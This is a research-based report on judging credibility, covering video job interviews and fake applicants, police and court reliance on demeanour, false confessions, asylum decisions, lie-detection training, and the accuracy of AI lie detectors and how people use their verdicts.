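A video interview can put candidates at a disadvantage even when the connection is perfect. *Off-camera gaze decreases evaluation scores in a simulated online job interview* explains that a webcam usually sits above the screen, so a candidate who looks at the interviewer's eyes appears to be looking down. To seem to make eye contact, the candidate has to look at the camera instead of the interviewer's face.

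### How employers have responded to fake applicants

In 2025 and 2026, employers had a new reason to distrust video interviews because some applicants were using AI to pose as someone else. The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026) describes one advertisement for a remote job that drew AI-written applications, an impersonator and a recruiter scam.

Surveys suggest that many recruiters have encountered fake applicants, but they do not show how common such applicants are. In The Hackett Group's *2026 Candidate Fraud Quick Poll Results* (2026), 67% of recruiting staff had encountered suspected fraud in the past year. If each recruiter saw 200 candidates a year, about one suspected fraud in every 180 candidates would be enough to produce that figure. Bizcommunity's *Verification essential as both sides fear fraud in hiring process* reports that 45% of hiring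 professionals had dealt with someone who misrepresented their identity, based on a survey by First Advantage, which sells background checks.

A survey of applicants gives a better estimate of the starting probability. In a survey of 3,000 jobseekers by the research firm Gartner, 6% admitted to posing as someone else in an interview or having someone pose as them, according to The Decoder. The true share may be higher, since some people will not admit it. If an employer starts from 6%, an ordinary "lie" verdict raises the probability to only about 7%. A visibly synthetic face would be much stronger evidence, but an interviewer's general unease would not.

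Some employers no longer rely on video interviews. The Decoder reports that companies such as Cisco and Google are bringing back in-person ones. In *Just 26% of Job Applicants Trust AI Will Fairly Evaluate Them* (2025), Gartner also recommends in-person interviews, along with tighter background checks and identity verification. It reports that 62% of candidates would be more likely to apply if an employer required an in-person interview. By October 2026, The Irish Times' *Human resources doesn’t need to be the CIA* (2026) had called the new identity checks a depressing consequence of an AI arms race in recruitment.

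Only 7% of recruiting leaders were using software to validate identity documents when Gartner surveyed them in 2024, according to Greenhouse's *Mitigate rising candidate fraud through identity verification*. Such software typically compares a photo ID with a selfie. HR Leader's *Candidate fraud* argues for using it early, because traditional background checks often come late and rely on identity details that the candidate supplied.

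These measures can establish who a candidate is, but someone with a valid passport can still invent a past job. Meeting in person also removes glitches and avatars, but seeing a speaker seems to add little to observers' accuracy, so there is little reason to expect interviewers to detect more lies that way. To find out whether the candidate held the job, someone has to contact the former employer.

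If interviewers check only the candidates who made them uneasy, people with poor internet connections or foreign accents will probably face more checks, while a fluent impostor may face none. Gartner advises employers to build checks into the recruiting system instead of watching individual candidates. An employer who verifies every finalist does not have to rely on the interviewer suspecting the right person.

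## Confidence in credibility judgments by police, courts and asylum officials

Detectives, jurors and asylum officials often have to judge stories that nobody can fully check. A detective's certainty early in an investigation can affect the evidence that ends up in the case. Once the case reaches a court or tribunal, the law sets how sure the decision-maker must be and which side loses if they are not sure enough.

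### Police investigators compared with students

Many American detectives learn the Reid technique, which begins with an interview to judge whether a suspect is lying. If the detective thinks so, an accusatory interrogation follows. The technique's developers claim that training lets investigators judge this with 85% accuracy. Kassin, in *On the Psychology of Confessions*, recalls asking investigators whether their methods might make innocent people confess. Their most common answer was that they do not interrogate innocent people.

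He describes two cases in which demeanour made someone a suspect. Detectives in Florida suspected Tom Sawyer of murder because he blushed and seemed embarrassed. They did not know that he had a social anxiety disorder. They interrogated him for 16 hours until he confessed, but a judge threw the confession out. In California, detectives suspected 14-year-old Michael Crowe because he showed too little emotion about his sister's death. He also confessed, and prosecutors dropped the charges after her blood turned up on a drifter's clothing.

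*He's Guilty!* (Meissner and Kassin, 2002) compared 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario with 40 students, half of whom had some training in detecting lies. Each person watched eight suspects deny a mock crime that four of them had committed. The investigators were no more accurate than the students, but they judged more of the denials to be lies and were more confident. Kassin later described the investigators as less accurate than the students, but the 2002 paper reported that neither training nor experience affected how well people told lies from truths, so the safer conclusion is that experience brought no benefit.

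Investigators might say "lie" so often because they distrust everyone, or because they presume that suspects are guilty. Either tendency should make them disbelieve denials, but only general distrust should make them disbelieve confessions. In *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) filmed prison inmates confessing to their own crime and to one they had not committed. They played ten confessions, five of them false, to 61 students and 57 investigators. In a second experiment, they told 21 new students and 20 new investigators that exactly half of the confessions were true.

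| | Students | Investigators | Students told "half are true" | Investigators told "half are true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.8% | 48.3% | 53.8% | 48.5% |
| True confessions believed | 62.9% | 63.8% | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| False confessions believed | 46.1% | 67.1% | 45.7% | 53.0% |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 6.21 | 7.35 | 5.74 | 7.03 |

The investigators in the first experiment believed two-thirds of the false confessions, which suggests that they presumed guilt. That presumption cannot fully explain their errors, because it would also have led them to believe more of the true confessions than the students did, and they did not. They believed true and false confessions about equally often, so their belief in a confession was no evidence that it was true.

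Everyone judged the same ten confessions, which makes the comparison between the groups fair. However, only five of the confessions were false, so one or two persuasive inmates could account for much of the gap. The inmates also invented their stories within minutes. A false confession in a real case may follow hours of questioning and include details the suspect learned from the police, so it could be harder to recognise.

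Across all 118 people in the first experiment, those who were more confident tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −.23). Most of this correlation arises because investigators were both more confident and less accurate than students. That difference alone would produce a correlation of about −.16, even if confidence were unrelated to accuracy within each group. The result is therefore a reason not to prefer a confident investigator's judgment to a hesitant student's, but it provides little evidence about whether to prefer a confident investigator's judgment to a hesitant investigator's.

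Telling people that half the confessions were true removed most of the investigators' bias, but the investigators remained more confident than the students. Kassin and his co-authors conclude that the instruction did not lower confidence. Yet among people who watched video, average confidence was significantly lower in the second experiment (6.34) than in the first (6.91). The instruction may have made both groups somewhat less sure, but the two experiments tested different people at different times.

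It is unclear when investigators become confident. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* cites research in which experienced officers were more confident than novices and held stronger stereotypes about liars. But among the 57 investigators who judged confessions, years of service had almost no correlation with confidence (.04). They had served for 11 years on average, so confidence may rise early in a career and then level off.

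### How certainty shapes an interrogation

A detective who feels sure a suspect is guilty can act in ways that make the suspect look guilty to others. In *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room*, Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) paired 104 students as interrogators and suspects. Half of the suspects had committed a mock theft. Independently of this, the researchers led half of the interrogators to believe that most suspects were guilty, and the other half that most were innocent.

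In an experiment with students playing both roles, interrogators who expected guilt asked more questions that presumed it and pressed harder for a confession. Another 78 students who listened to recordings tended to judge those suspects guilty. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) explains that the pressure made suspects sound defensive, even innocent ones. The experiment had only 13 pairs in each combination of guilt and expectation, but the review cites later support from interviews conducted by police officers.

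If a prosecutor watches such an interrogation and agrees that the suspect seems guilty, that agreement is weaker evidence of guilt than it appears, because the detective's certainty has influenced the behaviour the prosecutor is judging.

The pressure can also produce a confession. American police may legally lie to suspects about the evidence against them. In one experiment that the 2025 review describes, researchers falsely accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. When a supposed witness said she had seen it, the share who signed a confession rose from 48% to 94%. The stakes were far lower than in a murder case, but some of the students came to believe they had done it.

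Innocent people may also be too confident that others will see the truth. In a mock-theft experiment, Kassin and Norwick found that 81% of innocent suspects gave up their right to silence, compared with 36% of guilty ones. Many of the innocent said they had nothing to hide.

Later stages of a case often fail to correct these mistakes. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick cite a study of 60 proven or probable false confessions, in which 73% of the defendants who went to trial were convicted. Knowing about a confession can also sway witnesses and forensic examiners, so evidence that seems to confirm the confession may partly result from it. The 2025 review recommends that police have evidence against a suspect before they begin an accusatory interrogation. Under that rule, a detective who became suspicious because Tom Sawyer blushed could have investigated him further but could not have begun the 16-hour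 interrogation on that basis alone.

### What courts say about demeanour

Curci and colleagues observe that legal systems in different countries recommend judging witnesses by signs that research has called into question. In the United States, the Ninth Circuit's model jury instructions list a witness's manner while testifying among the things jurors may consider. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court gave demeanour as a reason for appeal courts to defer to trial judges, because only the trial judge sees and hears the witness.

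Appeal courts still have reasons to defer to trial judges even if demeanour is weak evidence of honesty. The Supreme Court also pointed to trial judges' experience in finding facts and to the extra work of deciding them twice. An appeal court could accept those reasons and still give no weight to a trial judge's remark that a witness looked honest.

Appeal courts elsewhere have become more sceptical of judging honesty by demeanour. Australia's High Court acknowledged in *Fox v Percy* (2003) that research casts doubt on anyone's ability to tell truth from falsehood by appearances. In *R v Rhayel* (2015), the Court of Appeal for Ontario warned that culture, stereotypes and courtroom pressure can affect demeanour, and that people often mistake sincerity for truthfulness.

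In *SS (Sri Lanka)* (2018), an asylum applicant argued before England's Court of Appeal that the judge had taken so long to write the decision that he could no longer have remembered the applicant's demeanour. Lord Justice Leggatt replied that relying on demeanour is "usually unreliable and often dangerous". He said that judges should instead compare what a witness says with the other evidence, an approach under which forgetting a witness's demeanour does little harm.

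Judging testimony by its content is also risky, because it often depends on assumptions about memory. If a complainant cannot describe the room where an assault took place, a juror has to decide whether a real victim would remember it. Helm and Growns (2022), in *Predicting and projecting memory*, tested a simple version of this judgment with 323 people in Britain. Those who predicted which faces they themselves would remember did better than chance, but those who made the prediction for someone else did not.

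In a second experiment, Helm and Growns varied how participants saw each face but always gave the same description of how another person had seen it. Participants' predictions about the other person still depended on how they had seen the face themselves, even though this was irrelevant. A juror who has studied a defendant's face for days may therefore overestimate how well a witness who saw it for 15 seconds would remember it. Legal systems often encourage jurors to draw on their own experience of memory, which could make this mistake more likely. The experiments involved only faces, so they don't show how well jurors judge memory for events or rooms.

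### Standards of proof as confidence thresholds

A standard of proof sets how sure a decision-maker must be before one side can win. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which English judges usually explain to jurors as being "sure". Most civil courts ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not. The criminal standard is higher because convicting an innocent person is usually considered much worse than acquitting a guilty one.

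Demeanour should matter only when the other evidence puts a case very close to the threshold for proof. Suppose the outcome depends on whether one witness is telling the truth, and a juror can read demeanour as well as the observers in Bond and DePaulo's compilation. Judging the witness truthful then multiplies the odds that the witness is honest by 1.15, and judging the witness a liar multiplies them by 0.83. The table shows when either judgment should change the outcome. Courts do not define standards of proof as exact percentages, so the first and third thresholds are only illustrations.

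| Standard | Threshold | Demeanour matters if the other evidence makes honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 95% | 94.3% to 95.8% likely |
| More likely than not | 50% | 46.5% to 54.7% likely |
| A low standard, such as some asylum law uses | 10% | 8.8% to 11.8% likely |

If the other evidence makes it 80% likely that a complainant is honest, a juror who also finds her manner convincing should be about 82% sure. The juror may feel 99% sure, but the evidence doesn't support the extra 17 points, which may reflect only how easily the juror reached a verdict.

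When instructions define proof by how sure jurors feel, a juror who is sure because of a witness's manner appears to have met the standard, even if the evidence falls well short of it. It would be better to ask jurors which facts they would point to if they had never seen the witness than to ask them to be more certain.

Unlike the clips in these experiments, testimony in court can last for hours, and cross-examination may expose contradictions. But contradictions are in what the witness says, so a judge can also find most of them by reading the transcript.

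### Remote hearings

Courts began to rely heavily on remote testimony in 2020. Bild and colleagues report that audio hearings in England and Wales increased by 500% and video hearings by 340% soon after lockdown began. Their third experiment shows how sound quality could affect the two sides differently.

Participants read about a parent whose car had hit a child outside a school, and rated the driver's guilt from 0 to 100. They then heard a prosecution witness and a defence witness disagree about how far the car had been from the child when the child ran out. One witness's audio was clear and the other's had an echo.

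Audio quality affected participants' views of the driver's guilt as well as their trust in the witnesses. Those who heard the defence witness in clear audio lowered their guilt ratings, while those who heard the prosecution witness in clear audio changed theirs much less. The effect was modest, explaining about 5% of the variation in how much ratings changed, and was clearer for negligent driving than for the more serious charge of dangerous driving.

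The analysis included only the 118 of 205 participants who correctly reported both distances. This helps rule out the possibility that people misheard the evidence, but those who listened carefully enough to pass may differ from ordinary jurors. Participants did not rate how sure they were, so the experiment shows a loss of credibility but cannot show whether their certainty changed.

Bild and colleagues also suggest that a distorted question could make a witness less sure what a lawyer is asking, and so less convincing in reply. A judge could tell jurors that a bad connection is to blame rather than the witness, but the experiments did not test whether such a warning works.

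Records from real hearings cover more serious decisions but make causes harder to identify. Diamond, Bowman and colleagues (2010), in *Efficiency and Cost*, studied bail in Cook County, Illinois, which moved most felony bail hearings to video in 1999. Average bail rose by about half for the offences that moved to video but did not change significantly for the few that kept live hearings, which makes a general increase in bail a less likely explanation. But the county chose which offences to move, so something else could have affected those cases at the same time. Bail also depends on much more than whether a defendant seems honest.

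In *Remote Adjudication in Immigration*, Eagly (2015) found that detained people in the United States were more likely to be deported if their hearings took place by video. Judges did not reject their claims at a higher rate, but people on video were less likely to hire a lawyer or apply to stay. The courts had not assigned people to video at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

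Eagly's result is a reason not to assume that disbelief explains every bad outcome of a remote hearing. Better sound and more accurate judges will not help people who do not apply. Disbelief also may not explain the lower parole rate in hearings with glitches.

### Asylum applicants who cannot explain themselves

Asylum officials often have little evidence besides the applicant's own account. They may ask why the applicant forgot a date, returned to a dangerous town or failed to mention something earlier. If the answer seems weak, they may conclude that the whole story is a lie.

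*"I must have been confused." Thinking about thinking in refugee status decision-making* (Hynie, O'Hagan and colleagues, 2026) examines the assumption that honest people can explain their own mental processes. Hilary Evans Cameron, a co-author of the paper, had earlier studied 89 decisions with others and found that officials often relied on this assumption when they concluded that someone was lying. One applicant, for example, said they remembered an event poorly because almost three years had passed. Another said he had returned to danger because he felt that the groups who wanted to harm him would have forgotten about him after five years. Officials rejected both explanations.

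The review covers 108 studies of how well adults understand their own memory, motives and decisions. People were rarely completely unaware of how they reached a decision, but their understanding was often incomplete or wrong, and sometimes they could not put it into words. An honest applicant may therefore give no explanation for a decision, or different explanations at different times.

Hynie and colleagues left out studies of people with post-traumatic stress disorder, and did not expect participants in the remaining studies to resemble refugees. They argue that this does not affect their main point, because if people who are not fleeing persecution often fail to explain their own thinking, officials have no reason to expect refugees to do better.

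That argument shows that a failure to explain cannot prove dishonesty, but the failure could still be weak evidence of it. Its value as evidence depends on how often honest and dishonest applicants fail. If 40% of honest applicants and 50% of dishonest ones could not explain a gap in their story, the failure would multiply the odds of a lie by 1.25, about as much as an ordinary "lie" verdict. If dishonest applicants prepared better explanations than honest ones, the failure would be slight evidence of honesty. The review did not compare liars with truth tellers, so it cannot show which of these is true.

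Other common reasons for doubt may also have little to do with honesty. Many applicants speak in a second language, which makes observers less inclined to believe them. An official who notices both a hesitant voice and a poor explanation may feel surer that the applicant is lying than one who notices only one of these. But if both result from the strain of the interview, the second sign adds very little evidence.

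### When the applicant carries the burden of proof

Asylum applicants usually have to prove their claims, so an official who cannot decide whether to believe an applicant's account may refuse the claim. Many countries soften this rule with a low standard of proof. In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), the US Supreme Court suggested that even a one-in-ten chance of persecution could be enough for asylum.

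That figure concerns the risk of future persecution, and an official may demand more certainty about past events. In Canada, applicants generally have to prove the facts of their story on the balance of probabilities, even though they can qualify with a risk of persecution below 50%. Britain's Nationality and Borders Act 2022 introduced the same standard for part of the decision, including whether an applicant really fears persecution. A low standard for the risk protects applicants less when the standard for believing their story is higher.

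The UN refugee agency's handbook advises officials to give applicants the benefit of the doubt, but only when they are satisfied that the applicant is generally credible. An honest applicant who makes a poor impression, such as one whom an official distrusts because of an unexplained gap, may therefore not receive it.

Suppose an echo makes decision-makers five percentage points less sure that a speaker is honest. If the speaker is the main prosecution witness, confidence might fall from 97% to 92%, and a jury that needs to be 95% sure would acquit. This protects an innocent defendant but also frees a guilty one, in which case some of the harm falls on a truthful complainant. If the speaker is an asylum applicant whose story has to be more likely true than not, a fall from 53% to 48% would lead to refusal, and an honest applicant may then be sent back to danger.

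Doubt about a defence witness can hurt a defendant too, as the experiment on sound quality suggests. But the prosecution still has to prove its case, so the jury can acquit without believing that witness. An asylum applicant often has no witness but themselves and no opponent who must prove the story false. Under the UN handbook, officials should share the work of establishing the facts with the applicant, so an official who is unsure can look for a medical report or information about the applicant's home country before refusing the claim.

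## Whether training, questioning and AI tools raise accuracy or only confidence

Employers and police forces try to detect lies better by training observers, changing how interviewers ask questions, or adding software. Any of these could make people more accurate, more confident, both or neither. Many researchers have measured only accuracy, which leaves open whether methods that improve it also make people overconfident.

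### Training in the signs of lying

In *I'm Innocent!* (Kassin and Fong, 1999), observers trained in the signs of lying that the Reid technique teaches were less accurate than untrained observers, but they were more confident and gave more reasons for their verdicts. The 40 observers judged recordings of interrogators questioning 16 volunteers, who had either committed a mock crime, such as shoplifting, or done something similar but innocent. All the volunteers had an incentive to deny involvement.

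The extra reasons may explain the extra confidence, since Koriat found that people feel surer when more information comes to mind. The fall in accuracy is less certain, because the experiment had few observers and suspects.

Of the 57 investigators who judged prison inmates' confessions, 33 had received special training in detecting lies or interviewing. Kassin and colleagues found no significant link between this training and either accuracy (a correlation of −.13) or confidence (.19), but trained investigators believed more of the false confessions (.27). The investigators were not assigned to training at random, so those who already tended to presume guilt may have been more likely to take it.

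Training looks more effective across a larger body of research. A meta-analysis of 30 experiments found that it improved accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations on average. If observers' scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points, that is a gain of four percentage points, from 54% to 58%. Training in what liars and truth tellers say helped more than training in body language or tone of voice. The meta-analysis combined measures of accuracy, so it cannot show whether training raised confidence more than accuracy.

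In the 11 experiments with separate results for lies and truths, training improved accuracy by 0.42 standard deviations on lies but only 0.06 on truths. A gain on lies alone can come from greater suspicion, as when observers distrust second-language speakers. For example, a course that taught nothing useful but made observers say "lie" more often might raise accuracy on lies from 47% to 55% while lowering it on truths from 61% to 53%.

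The most likely explanation for the average result is that trained observers became slightly better at telling lies from truths and also more willing to say "lie". Suspicion alone would have lowered accuracy on truths, while greater skill alone would normally have improved accuracy on both truths and lies. When courses taught signs of honesty instead, accuracy improved only on truths, which also suggests that training affects which answer people favour.

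Some programmes have produced much larger gains. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, describe one in which experienced American police officers went from barely above chance to about 90% accuracy after eight hours of training. They do not think the method is ready for use, partly because much of the evidence for it comes from a single laboratory.

Experiments in which people judge a series of statements can overstate a method's value, because the observers learn during the test what counts as long or detailed in that set. A detective with one suspect has no such comparison. Brennen and Magnussen suggest analysing only each observer's first verdict.

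### Feedback

Telling observers whether they were right, which they seldom find out outside the laboratory, had only a small effect on accuracy in the training experiments. In one experiment, neither accurate nor false feedback helped. This would be expected if the statements contain little evidence of whether the speaker is lying, because observers cannot learn which signs to trust when liars and truth tellers barely differ.

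The meta-analysis does not show whether feedback improves calibration. In principle, people who feel 70% sure and learn that they were right 54% of the time should become less confident, if they accept the result. That would improve their calibration but not their resolution, because an overall score does not show which verdicts were right.

A personal score from a short test can also mislead. An observer whose true accuracy is 54% has about an 18% chance of getting at least 11 of 16 clips right, a score that would seem to justify 70% confidence. Telling observers how accurate people are on average would avoid this problem, unless they assumed they were better than average.

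### Questions that produce evidence

Unlike someone watching a recorded interview, an interviewer can obtain better evidence. In a method called strategic use of evidence, the interviewer initially holds back what they know. Suppose a camera recorded an employee entering a storeroom from which money later disappeared. The interviewer asks the employee to describe the afternoon in their own words, then asks where they went, and then reveals the footage a little at a time. An honest employee who went in to fetch paper will probably say so, while a guilty one may contradict the footage by denying having been there.

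Brennen and Magnussen consider this the best general advice available to practitioners. Anyone can examine the contradiction afterwards, so the result depends much less on how well the interviewer reads people. The method requires some evidence to begin with, and an innocent employee may have forgotten a brief visit to the storeroom.

Interviewers can also ask for details that someone could check, such as a card payment or the name of a witness. Truth tellers give more of these than liars, who may fear that someone will check. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, put the accuracy of judging by checkable details at about 60%. According to Brennen and Magnussen, most studies of this method were small, and the researchers who proposed it took part in many of those with the largest effects. Interviewers can also check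 the details themselves, for example by calling the named witness, and this could settle whether the person is lying.

Other methods try to make lying harder, for example by asking unexpected questions or encouraging people to say more. Loconte, Festor and colleagues cite an accuracy of 71% for these methods, compared with 56% for standard interviews. But Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, cite a different meta-analysis that found 60%, or 55% after correcting for unpublished negative results. Critics of the more favourable research argue that its strongest support came from the least reliable data.

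All of these figures measure accuracy. Interviewers who have learned a special method may also feel more confident in their verdicts, but if their true accuracy is 55%, they would have almost no reason to feel that way.

### Judging by detail alone

Verschuere and colleagues tried a simpler remedy. They told people to ignore everything except how detailed a statement is. Truth tellers can draw on a memory of what happened, while liars have to invent details and risk exposure if they invent too many. In one of the nine experiments, four interviewers questioned 44 people who all claimed to have been looking for a place to study, though 21 had stolen an exam paper in a mock crime. The interviewers rated each account from 0 to 10 for detail and classed scores of 6 or more as truthful.

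The interviewers were right about 91% of the truths and 67% of the lies, or 79% overall. With so few interviews, the 95% confidence interval for the overall figure runs from about 65% to 89%. No group of interviewers judged without the rule, so the experiment does not show how much the rule helped.

Other experiments included a comparison. In *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024) also tested the rule on speakers whose eye contact was misleading because liars looked at the interviewer and truth tellers looked away.

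| Experiment | Judging by detail alone | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Verschuere and colleagues, 146 people | 58.9% | 54.3% (four cues, including detail) |
| Verschuere and colleagues, 405 people | 66.4% | 59.1% (several cues, including detail) |
| Lob and colleagues, 109 people | 60.9% | 52.6% (any cues they liked) |
| Lob and colleagues, 43 people, ordinary eye contact | 83.5% | 57.1% (any cues they liked) |
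| Lob and colleagues, 45 people, misleading eye contact | 59.5% | 56.8% (any cues they liked) |

The first two rows suggest that people lose accuracy when they add weaker cues to a good one. This fits the autism experiment, in which observers noticed that the true accounts were more detailed but did not use the difference in their verdicts. Zickfeld and Elbæk note in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* that the detail group in the larger experiment also had an explicit decision rule. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from knowing how to turn a rating into a verdict.

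The rule gave almost no advantage when eye contact was misleading, even though observers were told to consider only detail. Eye contact may not be the whole reason, because lies and truths also differed less in detail in those videos (4.5 against 6.5 out of 10) than in the ordinary set (3.0 against 7.0). Each set also had only eight speakers.

Lob and colleagues asked people how difficult the task was, which is the closest these experiments came to measuring confidence. People who used the rule rated the difficulty at about 6 out of 10 in both sets of videos, compared with nearly 8 for those who judged freely, so the task felt easier even when the rule hardly helped. Difficulty is not the same as confidence, and in an earlier experiment the rule did not consistently make the task feel easier. Still, users could easily trust the rule too much when it fails.

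One experiment, reported in *Arabic within culture forensic interviews* (2024), measured both accuracy and confidence. Arabic speakers judged either a truthful or a lying interviewee. Only 23% of those told to look for detail recognised the liar, compared with 43% of those without the instruction, yet the two groups were similarly confident. People told to look for detail also found the interviewees more believable, perhaps because even a false account contains some details. Another liar might have given a different result. The paper also reports an overall figure of 47% for the liar, which is hard to reconcile with 23% and 43%.

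*How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* accepts that the amount of detail is the most diagnostic verbal cue but calls it unsuitable for detecting lies. Researchers usually count details in a transcript, which a border guard who has to decide at once cannot do. In the live interviews, the interviewers used a quick rating instead of a count, which partly answers this objection.

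A fixed cut-off of 6 is harder to defend because some honest people say little, and someone speaking a second language may find it harder to add detail. Verschuere and colleagues also expect liars with more at stake to embellish their stories. They claim only that the rule works when people describe a past event and honest speakers are willing and able to give specifics.

### Why better evidence should make confidence more useful

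A method that improves accuracy should also give observers more reason to trust some verdicts over others. At 66% accuracy, the level of the larger group that judged by detail, an observer with perfect insight would get about 79% of their most confident third of verdicts right, and 55% of their least confident third. At 54% accuracy, those figures would be 57% and 51%.

Better evidence also varies more from case to case, as it does for eyewitnesses. An interviewer who has caught a suspect contradicting a recording has good reason to be more confident than one who has only a vague story to judge.

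Observers will benefit only if they base their confidence on the evidence and not on how easy the judgment felt. An interviewer using the detail rule could base it on how far an account's score is from the cut-off, and so be more confident about a 9 than a 6. Verschuere and colleagues could test this idea with their existing ratings by checking whether verdicts far from the cut-off were right more often.

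### How accurate AI lie detectors are

Software that analyses the wording of a statement can detect lies much more accurately than unaided observers. These programs typically learn from statements that researchers have labelled as true or false. Loconte, Festor and colleagues combined results for 3,653 computer models and found an average accuracy of 74.4%. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, were about one percentage point less accurate than older statistical methods.

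An employer or court would probably get less than 74% accuracy. Accuracy was about five points lower when researchers tested a program on a different collection of statements from the one it was trained on, and they had tested only 24% of programs this way. In some studies, accuracy fell to chance when the subject changed, for example from opinions to intentions.

Much of this research is also about fake online reviews. In the most widely reused collections, the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a program could score well partly by telling the two groups of writers apart.

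Language models that have not learned from labelled examples are about as accurate as people at detecting lies. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 700 texts, including hotel reviews, court testimony and interviews about cheating. Of the 39,200 verdicts, 54.6% were correct and 58.3% were "true", close to the human averages of 54% and 57%. Stronger models were available by late 2026 and may do better.

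For each verdict, the models received the principles of one of seven theories of deception. Half of the time they also received relevant passages from publications about that theory, which made no difference to accuracy. The choice of theory affected how often the models answered "true" more than how often they were right. The share of "true" verdicts ranged from 32% with a theory about checkable details to 88% with Levine's truth-default theory, while average accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8%. Training courses that teach signs of lying or signs of honesty may have a similar effect on people's verdicts.

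Markowitz and Levine analysed the models' verdicts and written reasons, not how sure the models were, so it remains open whether a language model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy on human lies. For a model with 54.6% accuracy, confidence could not track accuracy closely enough to be of much use. It could be more useful for a program with 74% accuracy. If that program's confidence reflected all its evidence, the most confident third of its verdicts would be right about 90% of the time.

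### What observers do with an AI's verdict

People who use an accurate lie detection program may still judge inaccurately. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), 2,040 people each read one statement about a stranger's weekend plans and decided whether to accuse the writer of lying. They knew that half of the statements were lies. Some had no help, some automatically saw the verdict of an algorithm that was 67% accurate, and others could pay a small fee to see it. Of those with the choice, 31% asked for the verdict.

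| Observers | Accused the writer | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 19% | 46% |
| Saw its verdict automatically | 30% | 56% |
| Chose to see its verdict | 58% | 58% |
| Chose not to see it | 20% | 47% |

People who asked for the verdict do not seem to have been unusually suspicious already. In another group, the researchers withheld the verdict from everyone who asked, and those who asked accused the writer 28% of the time, not significantly more than the 21% among those who did not. But when the algorithm's verdict was "lie", people who had chosen to see it accused the writer 85% of the time, compared with 40% for people who saw it automatically.

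That willingness to accuse would be dangerous where lies are less common. The algorithm flagged about 81% of the lies but also about 47% of the truths. If 20 of 100 job applicants were lying, it would flag about 16 liars and 38 honest people. Von Schenk and colleagues asked observers for a verdict but not for a confidence rating, so it is unclear whether those who followed the algorithm felt sure or just less responsible for the accusation.

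People can also rely too little on an accurate AI. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people ten statements each, with verdicts from a fictitious AI that was right either 89% or 54% of the time. The AI gave its verdict and confidence on a single scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and people answered on the same scale. When the AI judged a statement a lie, people's answers were on average 19 points further towards "true" than the AI's. When it judged a statement true, their answers were only 5 points further towards "lie". Their answers differed most from the AI's when it was most confident that a statement was a lie.

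The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen truth would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie. The better AI scored 90% alone, but people who had seen its verdicts scored 76%. With the weaker AI, people scored 57% and the AI 54%, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, letting people overrule or adjust the judgments of a program with 69% accuracy reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

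Overconfidence seems to be part of the problem. People who thought they were better than the AI departed further from its verdicts (a correlation of .34). Even those with the 89% accurate AI, who correctly recalled its accuracy, rated themselves slightly better than it on average (5.95 on a scale from 1, meaning the AI was better, to 10, meaning they were).

The experiment is weaker evidence about how people respond to an AI's confidence. Some of the pattern is arithmetic, since someone who keeps the slider near the middle ends up further from −45 than from −5. The researchers also assigned the AI's confidence at random, so its high-confidence accusations were no more likely to be right than its low-confidence ones. People's mistake with the 89% accurate AI was overriding its verdicts so often, whatever confidence it displayed. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with an AI that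 is right more often when it is more confident to find out whether its confidence can help people decide when to overrule it.
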